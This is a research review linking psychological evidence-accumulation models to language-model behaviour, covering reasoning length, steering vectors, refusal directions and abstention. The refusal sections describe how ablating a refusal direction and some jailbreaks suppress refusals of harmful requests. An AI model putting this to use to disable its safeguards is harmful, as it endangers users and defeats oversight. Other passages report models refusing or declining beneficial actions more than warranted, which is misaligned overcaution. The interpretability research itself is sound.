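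Puri and colleagues tested how much each change mattered by removing one at a time from the version that changed boundaries and non-decision times. The model reproduced only 22% to 56% of the cue's effect on response times without the boundary change, and 43% to 74% without the change in non-decision time, depending on the group and the type of cue. Versions that also changed the drifts fitted slightly better when the cue varied from trial to trial, but five of the eight drift estimates favoured the less likely response, which the researchers took as a sign of overfitting.

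These results are closer to Mulder's than the different parameter names suggest, because lowering an option's boundary in a race model has the same effect as raising its starting point. They are weaker evidence about difficult choices, because the direction of an arrow is obvious and the cue had little ambiguous evidence to influence. Puri and colleagues note that the studies reporting drift effects used harder tasks.

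### Repeating the last choice

People making a series of judgements tend to repeat their last answer, or to avoid repeating it, even when it gives no clue to the next one. The usual explanation was that the total from the previous decision had not fully decayed when the next one began, which gave one answer a head start. Urai and colleagues tested this on six datasets with 194 people in all, who judged moving dots, looked for faint patterns or listened for faint tones.

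The effect of a shifted starting point should have disappeared from the slowest responses, but the bias persisted there. The fitted parameters also suggested that the bias was in the drift. The drift was biased toward the previous choice in people who often repeated their choices, and away from it in people who often switched. The size of the starting-point shift did not predict who repeated. In five of the six datasets, the drift bias was significantly more closely related to repetition than the starting point was.

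The starting point did move a little, usually away from the previous choice, in both repeaters and switchers. This probably explains why a model with both kinds of bias fitted best in five datasets, although only the drift bias explained the differences between people. The shift in starting point may come from a brief rebound in the brain's motor areas after a button press, which would make the other button slightly easier to press next. This shift also faded faster than the drift bias, with a time constant of 1.4 trials compared with 2.4.

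Reward for being right can't be the main explanation, because the drift bias appeared after mistakes as well as correct answers, and in the two datasets where people received no feedback. The result also didn't depend on using the simplest form of the model. For one dataset, the researchers tried boundaries that closed in over time, and accumulators that leaked or reinforced themselves. The best-fitting version had a bias in the input to the accumulators, as though the previous choice had changed how people interpreted what they saw.

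Response times can't fully establish that the bias is in the drift, because the choices and times would be the same if the boundary for the favoured answer moved steadily closer during a decision while the other moved away. Urai and colleagues consider this unlikely because, in brain recordings, decision-related activity reaches the same level just before a response, however likely that response was beforehand. Prior expectations instead change how the activity builds up. The evidence about choice history is also correlational, since nobody assigned people to be repeaters or switchers.

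### Instructions to be cautious

Kloosterman, de Gee and colleagues (2019) imposed the bias themselves in *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*. Sixteen people watched a rapid stream of line patterns and pressed a button whenever they saw a square, which appeared in 75% of the trials. In some blocks, the researchers asked them to detect as many squares as possible and fined them for misses. In others, the researchers told them "Press only if you are really certain!" and fined them for false alarms.

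The criterion for reporting a square was −0.13 under the first instruction and 0.73 under the second. Based on the median counts, people reported about 87% of the squares under the first instruction and 70% under the second, while false alarms fell from about 15% to 2%. Discriminability changed much less, from 2.0 to 2.3, so in signal detection terms the instructions mostly changed people's willingness to say yes.

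A model in which the instructions could change the drift bias fitted better for 15 of the 16 people than one in which they could change the starting point, giving one answer a head start. The other parameters were equally free in both models. In the drift model, the estimated bias toward reporting a square was 2.08 when people were trying to catch as many squares as possible and −0.04, practically zero, when they were trying to be certain. The starting point, which this model held constant across instructions, was closer to the boundary for "no square". Caution was therefore the default in this experiment, and the instruction to catch as many squares as possible overcame it by adding to the drift.

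The evidence for drift over starting point is weaker than the large change in the estimate suggests. On the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, the two models scored 7,926 and 7,938, and Kloosterman and colleagues say that both matched individuals' response times about equally well when judged by eye. People pressed a button only when they saw a square, so there were no response times for decisions that no square was present. The instructions also changed the non-decision time and the distance between the boundaries. Brain recordings give some independent support for drift. A head start might have changed activity in sensory or motor areas before the stimulus, but the researchers found no such difference, and activity in the visual cortex predicted the strength of the drift bias.

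### Seeing differently or answering differently

A drift bias toward "square" could mean that people saw more squares, or that they more readily took the same impressions as evidence for a square. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023) separated these possibilities in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*. They showed 138 people a line and then asked them either to say whether it was longer or shorter than a reference line, or to reproduce its length. People did not know which task they would get until the line had disappeared.

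Each person received one of three pushes, which favoured answering "long" in some blocks and "short" in others. One was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter than it is. Another made long or short lines more common, and the third penalised one kind of mistake more heavily. The table gives the difference between the two directions of each push as Cohen's $d$, a standardised measure on which 0.8 is conventionally a large effect.

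| Push | Effect on "longer or shorter" | Effect on reproduced length |
|---|---|---|
| Arrowheads | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| More lines of one kind | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Higher penalty for one mistake | 1.08 | −0.12 |

All three changed people's decisions, but only the arrowheads changed the lengths people reproduced. The other two affected decisions, if anything, more than the arrowheads did, so they were not too weak to affect the reproductions. They seem to have changed people's answers but not what people saw.

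The researchers then ran only the decision task with 220 more people, to obtain usable response times. The base rates and penalties had a strong effect on the fastest fifth of responses and a weaker one on slower responses, as a head start would. The arrowheads had about the same effect at every speed, as a drift bias would, and longer arrowheads produced a larger fitted drift bias. The parameters matched the causes closely but not exactly, since base rates and penalties also changed the drift, and in one of the three experiments the penalties changed it more than the arrowheads did. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues conclude that one can't tell from the fitted parameters of a single push whether it changed perception.

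Their result makes it risky to infer from Kloosterman's drift bias that people saw more squares. The best policy includes a drift bias when the strength of the evidence varies between decisions, so their result may also help explain why penalties acted mainly through a head start in one experiment and through the drift in another. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues offer this explanation for their mixed results, but did not vary the difficulty systematically to test it.

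These experiments suggest the hypothesis that a push that looks like only a preference, such as an instruction to be more willing to help, may change how a language model weighs each piece of evidence in a request. Refusal rates measured at a single moment could not distinguish this from a head start, so a test would have to check whether the push adds more to the log-odds after more processing. Even if it did, researchers would still need a separate measure of how the model represents the request, comparable to the reproduced lines, to tell whether the push had changed that representation or only the model's answer.

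## What could serve as evidence, time and threshold in a language model

An accumulation model needs a running total, steps at which the total changes, a source of noise and a rule for stopping. At least four features of a language model could serve as the steps, though none fully fits the psychological models.

| Steps | What could accumulate | Where noise enters | What can end the process early |
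|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Log-odds, readable after each layer | Nowhere, apart from rounding | Nothing, in a standard model |
| Items in a prompt | A tally of the evidence | The items themselves vary | Nothing, unless the model may answer between items |
| Tokens of a reply | Text that changes the odds of what follows | The sampling of each token | A token that ends the reply |
| Reasoning tokens | Written intermediate results | The sampling of each token | A switch from reasoning to answering, or a length limit |

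### Layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network in which each layer adds an update to the activations it receives:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

The final state is therefore the sum of the initial state and every layer's update. Researchers follow a choice as it forms with the logit lens, which converts the activations after an earlier layer into logits in the same way the model converts its final activations. The difference between two options' logits is the log-odds of one over the other at that layer.

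Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used this method on 18 language models. Some questions had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois, because it is much larger than Springfield, the correct answer. The models generally took more layers to settle on the correct answer to these questions than to others. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, favoured the tempting cities in its middle layers before changing to the correct ones. Measures of these changes also improved predictions of human accuracy and response times, compared with using the final layer alone. Part of the delay may reflect mistakes, because the researchers assigned the maximum number of layers whenever a model never came to favour the correct answer.

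Other results look less like gradual accumulation. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested four small models on four-option multiple-choice questions. The Qwen model's accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing until layer 25, where it jumped to 87% on commonsense questions and 40% on graduate-level ones. An accumulator with a fixed boundary should take longer on harder questions. The Llama model's accuracy did jump later on the graduate-level questions, at layer 23 instead of 18, but for most combinations of model and question set the layer of the jump hardly changed.

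The jump might come from the logit lens itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the method assumes earlier activations are already in the format the output layer expects. If a model accumulated evidence in another format and converted it at layer 25, the lens would show a sudden decision even though the evidence had built up gradually.

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so a pass through them resembles a decision with a deadline rather than one that ends when the evidence reaches a boundary. The same prompt produces the same activations each time, apart from rounding differences. The linear ballistic accumulator is the closest match among the psychological models because it also has no noise within a decision.

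### Items in a prompt

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (*Counting on Thinking*, 2026) showed seven language models one letter per conversational turn and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. A model can solve this task by keeping a running total that goes up by one for the first target and down by one for the second. The basic version had 40 letters, about 22 of one and 18 of the other. The models had to wait for the last letter before answering, either directly or after writing out their reasoning.

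When the models answered directly, their probabilities were on average no better than a guess and depended mostly on the last few letters. A leaky accumulator would show the same recency effect. When the models reasoned first, every letter had nearly the same weight. In the examples the researchers inspected, the models had recounted the letters.

A transformer can do this because it can access all the earlier text at every step. Someone who has watched moving dots for a second can't look at them again, so their decision depends on what they retained. Equal weights in a language model therefore don't show that it kept a running total as it read. Xue and colleagues did not check the activations for a running total, so the models may have kept one that their direct answers didn't use. They cite earlier work in which a commercial model kept a running count of characters to predict line breaks.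 The models they studied used at most 12 billion parameters per token, and larger ones may do better.

A model normally cannot stop reading a prompt early. In a second experiment, Xue and colleagues let the models answer before the last letter and told them after each game whether they were right. Over ten games, the models became more confident but assigned less probability to the correct answer, and the last letter came to influence them more.

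### The four-button task

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested people and language models on a task in which evidence arrives over several rounds. In each round, the player presses one of four buttons and sees red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show it 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 rounds, the player must say which button is biased. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round, so players can't always press the same one.

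A red result raises the log-odds that the pressed button is the biased one, rather than any particular other button, by 0.59 (multiplying the odds by 1.8). A green result lowers them by 1.61 (dividing the odds by five). The ideal player adds up these changes, always presses the available button most likely to be biased, and names the most likely button at the end. This strategy identifies the biased button in 67.8% of games.

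The researchers recruited 50 people, of whom 46 completed all 100 games. They succeeded about 61% of the time, roughly as often as the best language models. To find out why players lost games, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each player would have succeeded by drawing the best conclusion from the results they had seen. The ideal player's success rate minus this figure is the sampling loss, which comes from choosing less useful buttons. This figure minus the player's actual success rate is the inference loss, which comes from drawing worse conclusions.

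Eight models played with both low and high reasoning effort. Extended reasoning cut their inference loss by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but their sampling loss by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, they lost 2.9 points through inference and 5.1 through sampling, whereas people lost 5.8 and 1.5. The difference does not seem to come from the models reasoning less about sampling, since one of them, gpt-oss-20b, used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on sampling and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final answer.

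To describe how players combined the evidence, the researchers fitted a memory that adds up the change $\Delta h_u$ from each round $u$, giving each round a weight:

$$h_T = \sum_{u=1}^{T} w_u\,\Delta h_u$$

A parameter, β, determines the weights:

| Value of β | Weight of round $u$ | Kind of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | Perfect: every round counts equally |
| Positive | $e^{-\beta(T-u)}$ | Forgetful: recent rounds count more |
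| Negative | $e^{\beta(u-1)}$ | Stubborn: early rounds count more |

If β is 0.5, a result from two rounds before the end has 37% of the weight of the last one, while if β is −0.5, the third result has 37% of the weight of the first. For the final choice, the model multiplies the memory by a number $\kappa_f$, adds any fixed preference for particular buttons, and applies softmax. The fixed preference is therefore a nudge whose size doesn't depend on the evidence.

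The most successful players had β close to zero. Extended reasoning usually moved language models toward that value and usually raised $\kappa_f$, which makes choices follow the memory more consistently. Across the language models, $\kappa_f$ alone accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss, so much of the benefit of reasoning may come from using the accumulated evidence more consistently rather than from accumulating it better.

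For all 38 players and conditions tested (counting the people as one), the fitted model predicted new choices better than each player's overall choice frequencies did. But those frequencies ignore the evidence, so this comparison can't show whether a player carries a memory from round to round or reads all the results afresh at the end. The task also has no boundary, because the experimenter decides how many rounds there are.

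Guiomar and colleagues looked for the predicted changes inside gpt-oss-20b. A simple linear method could recover the model's choices from its activations under both high and low effort. In one example game, the evidence shifted from favouring button C to button A around round 11. Under high effort, the activations moved away from their typical state for C at round 12 and settled near the state for A from round 14. Under low effort, they stayed near C throughout, consistent with a fitted memory that was slow to change. The activations came from the last five reasoning tokens before each choice, so they may reflect a choice the model had already made rather than the memory that produced it. The researchers describe the result as correlational and did not alter the activations to see whether the choice would change.

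### Tokens of a reply

Sampling adds noise that persists, because each chosen token becomes part of the text used to predict the next. Suppose a model complies with some request in 30% of its replies. After the first token, the chance of complying might be 90% in a quarter of replies and 10% in the rest. The average across replies is still 30%, and by the laws of probability it stays there after every later token. In individual replies, however, the chance moves toward 0% or 100% as the text settles whether the model complies.

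In a drift-diffusion process, the chance of ending at the upper boundary behaves in the same way. Researchers who look only at replies that ended in compliance will therefore see the chance of complying rise, on average, token by token, even if nothing was pushing the model toward complying.

Under greedy decoding, the prompt fixes the outcome from the start. With either greedy decoding or sampling, the end of a reply is a poor measure of when the model decided, because several paragraphs of explanation may follow the opening words of a refusal.

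### Reasoning length as response time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer and use more tokens on some problems than others, so the length of their reasoning is the closest equivalent to a human response time. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on seven tasks, including arithmetic, logic and visual puzzles, mainly using DeepSeek-R1. Within each task, the number of reasoning tokens correlated with people's average response times at between 0.34 and 0.89, according to Davidson's *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (2026). The average correlation was 0.57. Comparing whole tasks instead of individual problems gave a correlation of 0.97, but this rests on only seven points.

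Davidson extended the comparison to a task without correct answers. In the study, 1,854 people each judged 15 pairs of invented social media posts, choosing the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained a slur, people took 31% longer than on other pairs, and the models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer. Because Davidson assigned the slurs at random, the difficulty of the comparison must have caused these differences.

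For single decisions, the correlation between human response time and the length of the model's reasoning was only 0.15 to 0.19. Individual response times are very noisy, and even a prediction from the main effects of every feature Davidson varied would have correlated with them at only about 0.26. When Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Reasoning length therefore predicts which kinds of decision people find hard much better than it predicts how long a particular person will take.

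Problem length could explain some of the correlation in such studies, since longer texts take people longer to read and give a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between text length and human time, so it removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. Davidson's posts were all of similar length, so length is less likely to explain the correlation there.

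*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises deeper objections from critics. Dujmović argues that two systems can show similar patterns without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues accept this, and claim only that people and models allocate effort in similar ways. Yueqing Hu argues that the written steps may not reflect the computation that produces the answer. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to write more on certain kinds of problem. They point out that models write at length even about 2 + 2, and that raising the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed its accuracy on five of six tasks.

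Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings. At each setting, the correlation between the models' reasoning length and the time people took averaged about 0.89 across tasks. But this was a weak test, because the settings barely changed reasoning length on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on other tasks. The arithmetic results are stronger evidence that the models don't just follow a template. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models used more tokens on the kind of problem that should be harder, such as adding three numbers instead of two.

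For an accumulation account, the weak effect of the effort setting matters more than the correlations. People asked to be careful often set their boundaries further apart. Hu and Wang conclude that the effort setting mainly caps the amount of reasoning, so raising it may not move any boundary. Extended reasoning did help substantially in Guiomar's task, so experimenters need to check how much extra reasoning a setting produces on their own task.

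Token counts also depend on the amount of work. In Xue's task, the models' reasoning got longer mainly with the number of letters, and much less with how evenly the two targets were matched. Counting 60 letters takes more tokens than counting 20, even when the answer is obvious. Reasoning also doesn't reliably end once the model has enough evidence. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 often checked its work several more times after reaching the correct answer. The commitment point, after which the final answer no longer changes, may therefore be a better equivalent of decision time than the full length of the reasoning.

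### How a single step can imitate accumulation

Even in people, results that look like accumulation can have other causes. In *Probing the role of sequential sampling and integration in decisions* (Hajimohammadi, Mohr and colleagues, 2026), 16 people watched two overlaid striped patterns and then reported which had the higher contrast. On the difficult trials, the contrast differed for 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds, but the patterns always stayed on screen for 1.6 seconds after the difference began. People were more accurate when the difference lasted longer, as accumulation predicts.

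A model called extrema detection explained their accuracy just as well. In this model, the decider samples the evidence repeatedly without adding the samples up, and the first sample strong enough to cross a threshold determines the choice. Suppose each sample has a 3% chance of crossing the threshold for the right answer and a 1% chance of crossing the threshold for the wrong one, and the decider guesses if no sample crosses either. Accuracy then rises from 58% with 10 samples to 70% with 40, because with more samples, it is more likely that one will cross a threshold.

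A snapshot model, which used one sample from a random moment, fitted much worse. The researchers also fitted the models to brain recordings. This ruled out some alternatives, but one version of extrema detection still did about as well as accumulation. Hajimohammadi and colleagues note that extrema detection has also been competitive in fitting judgements about moving dots, the standard accumulation task.

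The letter-counting task avoids this ambiguity because every target letter counts equally and none can be extreme. With 22 of one letter and 18 of the other, a model that relied on one random letter would be right only 55% of the time, so good performance requires combining many letters.

But a language model could collect all the relevant evidence from the text in its final pass, calculate the log-odds once and compare them with zero. If every extra example in a prompt adds a similar amount to the log-odds, the model's choices would look like those of an accumulator that updated its total after each example. Longer reasoning on hard problems doesn't prove accumulation either, since a model could detect that a problem is hard and write more for that reason.

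### Predictions to test

A threshold applied once to the log-odds therefore makes some of the same predictions as an accumulator. Their predictions differ when the amount of deliberation or the timing of a nudge changes.

| Prediction | Single threshold | Accumulator |
|---|---|---|
| Two nudges add together in log-odds | Yes | Yes, at least approximately |
| A nudge changes percentages most near even odds | Yes | Yes |
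| A head start fades with deliberation | No | Usually |
| A drift nudge fades in the same way | No | No: it gains on the head start |
| The effect depends on when a push begins and how long it lasts | No | Yes |

With more deliberation, the effect of a head start may fade, level off or even grow, depending on the kind of accumulator. In all these cases, a drift nudge becomes stronger relative to a head start, so the most reliable test is to compare the two at several amounts of deliberation.

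The comparison should use log-odds, because a nudge's effect can seem to shrink in percentages even when it hasn't changed. Suppose deliberation moves a model's log-odds of complying from 0 to 3. A nudge that adds 1 to the log-odds raises the chance of complying by 23 percentage points before deliberation, but by only 3 afterwards.

It is also hard to give a language model a pure head start. A biased sentence at the beginning of a prompt stays in the text, and the model can use it at every step of its reasoning, so the sentence could act more like a drift nudge. A researcher could instead add a steering vector to the activations at one early token and compare this with adding a smaller vector at every token. Even the single addition may have a lasting effect, because later tokens can draw on the altered activations.

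Timing effects also need a control. In Xue's study, direct answers gave the last letters extra weight, but a model that favours recent text could do this without accumulating evidence. An early push might then seem to fade during reasoning only because more text separates it from the answer. An experimenter could test this by replacing the reasoning with irrelevant text of the same length. If the push fades just as much, the fading is due to distance rather than deliberation.

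## Steering vectors and system prompts: a shift in willingness or in the ability to tell cases apart

A model that starts refusing more requests may have become better at recognising harmful ones, or it may just refuse more readily. Signal detection theory treats the first as a change in discriminability (d′) and the second as a change in criterion (c), and researchers can separate them if they test both harmful and harmless requests. In 2026, several groups used these measures to study steering vectors and system prompts (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages) and found that both mostly changed the criterion.

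### How a steering vector shifts the log-odds

A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs, such as harmful and harmless requests. Researchers record the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the prompt:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding the vector at a strength of $\alpha$ changes the activations $h$ for a new input to

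$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Averaging removes most of what varies within each set, such as the requests' topics. But the vector also includes any accidental difference between the sets. If the harmful requests happened to be shorter, for example, the vector would partly represent length.

The effect on the model's choice is easiest to see at the last layer. The output layer computes each token's logit by multiplying the activations by fixed weights and adding up the results. If $w$ is the difference between two tokens' weights, the log-odds of one token over the other are $L = w\cdot h$. Steering changes them to

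$$L' = w\cdot(h+\alpha v) = L + \alpha\,(w\cdot v)$$

The added term does not depend on $h$, so every input gets the same shift. Suppose there are only two activations, with $w = (1, -0.5)$ and $v = (2, 1)$, so $w\cdot v = 1.5$. At a strength of 1, steering raises $w\cdot h$ from −4 to −2.5 for an input with activations $(-3, 2)$, and from 0 to 1.5 for one with activations $(1, 2)$. If harmful and harmless requests all move by the same amount, the distance between them stays the same, so steering changes the criterion without changing discriminability.

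Researchers usually add the vector at a middle layer, and later layers can alter its effect. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B along the weights of a linear classifier. Steering one layer had little effect because later layers corrected for the change, so the researchers had to steer seven layers at once. Steering along a difference of averages worked at a single layer.

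Many models also rescale their activations to a standard length just before the output layer. Apart from a constant factor, the log-odds are then

$$L' = \frac{w\cdot(h+\alpha v)}{\lVert h+\alpha v\rVert}$$

When $\alpha$ is small, the length in the denominator hardly changes and the shift is nearly proportional to $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, $L'$ approaches $w\cdot v/\lVert v\rVert$, which is the same for every input. This may partly explain why the effect of steering levels off at high strengths. Strong enough steering should also make the model give the same answer to every input, so that it can no longer tell cases apart.

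### One refusal direction or several

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) recounts that adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests, while removing it suppressed refusals of harmful ones.

Adding a direction moves every input by the same amount, while removing it takes away however much of it each input contains. Removal therefore changes harmful requests more than harmless ones. To the extent that a model relies on this direction to tell the two apart, removing it should reduce d′ as well as shift the criterion.

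Researchers have since found that many directions can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified sets of up to five mutually perpendicular directions in every model tested, and any positive combination of the directions in a set also controlled refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal or non-compliance, including refusing to write hate speech, declining a task the model cannot do, and not answering a question that is too vague. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

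Yet all 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. As the researchers increased the steering strength, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The directions differed mainly in the form of refusal they produced. Some led the model to cite a policy, for example, and others to ask for missing information.

The formula for $L'$ suggests how such different directions could have the same effect. Only the part of a vector that lies along $w$ changes the log-odds. If two directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with $w$ and nothing else in common, their similarity with each other is 0.49, but they shift the log-odds equally. The parts they don't share can still affect the wording.

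Joad and colleagues' test was better suited to finding a gain in discriminability than a loss. They used 50 prompts of each of four kinds: harmful prompts that the model normally refused, harmful ones it answered, harmless ones it refused and harmless ones it answered. Without steering, the model refused exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, so its d′ on this test was zero. Steering could have raised d′ by correcting the model's mistakes, but it mostly added refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

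*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) examined how many directions it takes to control refusal. In both models tested, one direction was enough to control refusals that result from safety training, and adding more helped very little. Three ways of computing the direction gave different directions that worked about equally well. But when a prompt instructed the model to refuse every request, including harmless ones, even five directions did not reliably control the refusals. A model can therefore refuse for reasons that the usual refusal direction does not represent.

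The reasons for refusing can also be partly separate inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) computed one direction for refusals due to a lack of knowledge and another for refusals due to safety. Adding either direction generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have answered, but the models gave different reasons depending on which direction was added. The increase in refusals was large in Llama models, moderate in Qwen models and smaller in Gemma models. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the same method to ambiguous questions.

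*Minionese* also describes a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues that separated a direction for harmfulness in the model's activations from one for refusal. The harmfulness direction came from the end of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction from a later token, just before the reply. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal even though the model still represented the request as harmful. These jailbreaks, like the rewards in the line-length experiment, changed the response more than the representation of what was being judged. The rewards changed whether people called a line long but not the length they reproduced.

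### Confidence and the policy applied to it

Whether a model answers a question or abstains depends on how confident it is and how much confidence it requires. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to change each separately in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave models questions from SimpleQA, a difficult test of factual knowledge, with four possible answers each. The models first had to choose one of the four. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen answer, after calibrating the models' probabilities on other questions. They then asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option.

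GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the 1,000 questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which ones much better than question difficulty did. In a logistic fit to its choices, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Near this implicit threshold, ten more percentage points of confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to change its confidence directly. They selected 25 questions for which its best answer was much more probable than abstaining, and 25 for which the gap was small. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the two sets differed in confidence but not in accuracy. They subtracted the average activations for the second set from those for the first to get a high-confidence vector, and scaled it to 3% of the typical size of the activations at each layer.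 They then added or subtracted up to twice this amount while the model answered 500 other questions.

| Steering | Questions on which Gemma abstained | Log-odds of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push toward low confidence | 66.5% | 0.69 |
| None | 28.2% | −0.93 |
| Strongest push toward high confidence | 7.0% | −2.59 |

The push toward low confidence raised abstention by 38 percentage points, and the opposite push lowered it by 21. In log-odds, the two effects are nearly equal, at 1.62 and 1.65, as one would expect if the vector shifted the log-odds by a constant amount in either direction. This comparison is rough, because the log-odds of an overall rate can hide differences between questions.

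Steering changed how many questions Gemma answered much more than how well it chose which ones to answer. Under the strongest low-confidence push, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Under the strongest high-confidence push, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right, so its answers were only slightly more accurate when it was most selective.

Kumaran and colleagues then estimated how much of the effect came from confidence and how much from the policy applied to it. They measured confidence by how much probability had moved from abstaining to the best answer. They measured policy by whether the model had become more or less likely to abstain at a given level of confidence. The change in confidence accounted for 67.1% of the effect and the change in policy for 26.2%. (The remainder is not exactly the direct effect, because the percentages don't add up neatly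 in a logistic model.)

The percentages overstate how cleanly this analysis separates the two. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained whenever the fifth option was more probable than any of the four answers. The researchers therefore measured confidence by a change in the same gap that determined the choice. A push that lowered the probability of the fifth option, without making the model any surer of its answer, would also have counted as a gain in confidence. The steering vector might well include such a push, because the researchers used the probability of abstaining to select the questions they made it from.

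They also tried to change the policy by telling models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, ranging from 0% to 100%. In GPT-4o, the stated threshold and the confidence measured earlier had similarly large effects on abstention. But GPT-4o was much more cautious than the instruction required. When its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated threshold of about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original wording until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that made it abstain most reliably at a threshold of 100%.

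These results show that confidence and the instructed threshold both affect the choice. They also show that a threshold instruction can work like a change of criterion, even in a model that follows it imprecisely. They don't rule out that the instruction changed the model's confidence, because the researchers measured confidence before giving the instruction.

### A fixed scale for the criterion

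On an ordinary benchmark, a model's measured criterion depends on the examples. The same model may look cautious on one test and permissive on another because the cases differ in difficulty. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions about whether using a tool would be wise in a given situation. A simple rule calculates how much the tool would help, so a benefit of zero means the same thing for every question and model.

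Each situation has a state $v$, which is a whole number of steps away from normal. A tool moves the state by $m$ steps, and the score is the reduction in the distance from normal:

$$\Delta U = |v| - |v+m|$$

Using the tool is wise if the score is above zero. For example, if a very dry room is two steps below normal, a humidifier that raises the moisture by two brings it back to normal and scores +2. In a dangerously wet room, three steps above normal, the same humidifier moves the room to five steps above normal and scores −2. An industrial dehumidifier, which lowers the moisture by three, scores −3 in the dry room and +3 in the wet one. All four questions require the same knowledge about the tools, so a model can't get them right just by knowing that humidifiers are useful.

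Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. For each one, they fitted a logistic curve to the share of questions that the model answered "Yes":

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\Delta U-\tau)}}$$

The slope, $a$, measures sensitivity and is the counterpart of d′. The crossing point, $\tau$, is the score at which the fitted chance of "Yes" is 50%, and serves as the criterion. Since the log-odds are $a\Delta U - a\tau$, a nudge of $\delta$ toward "Yes" lowers $\tau$ by $\delta/a$ and leaves $a$ unchanged. The same nudge therefore moves the crossing point further in a less sensitive model.

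Sensitivity generally increased with size within a model family. In Qwen3, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The criterion was less closely related to size. Two releases of Mistral Small, each with 24 billion parameters, had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10. With reasoning turned off, the researchers could estimate the criterion well for 21 models, and 18 of them answered "Yes" less often than the rule warranted.

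In some models, this apparent caution was a preference for the word "No". Dong and colleagues checked for this by asking reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. A model that is reluctant to act should say "Yes" more often to these. Four of the 16 models they tested kept saying "No", so they looked reluctant to act under one wording and eager under the other. The rest generally stayed cautious after the researchers accounted for this preference.

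### A response to the sign of the evidence

The observed answers don't show models becoming steadily more willing to act as the benefit increases, although the fitted curve suggests that they do. For the 21 models with a well-estimated criterion, the median rates were as follows.

| Score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of "Yes" | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

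The rate of "Yes" answers jumps between −1 and 0 and is nearly flat on either side. No model answered "Yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1. A step function with one rate on each side of the jump predicted new answers about as well as the logistic curve. The slope $a$ therefore mainly reflects the difference between the two plateaus rather than the effect of each additional unit of benefit. In 9 of the 21 models, the observed rate never reached 50%, so $\tau$ describes the fitted curve more than the model's behaviour.

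The step is also in a slightly odd place. Models accepted actions with a score of zero, which leave the situation no better, about as often as helpful ones. In every question with a zero score, the tool worked in the right direction but overshot a little. Models usually said "No" when the situation was already normal, so they seem to have judged mainly whether the tool pushed in the right direction.

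This counts against treating the score as the strength of evidence in an accumulation model. People judge the direction of moving dots more quickly and accurately when more of the dots move together, which accumulation models explain with a larger drift. FLIPACT shows no comparable increase with the size of the score.

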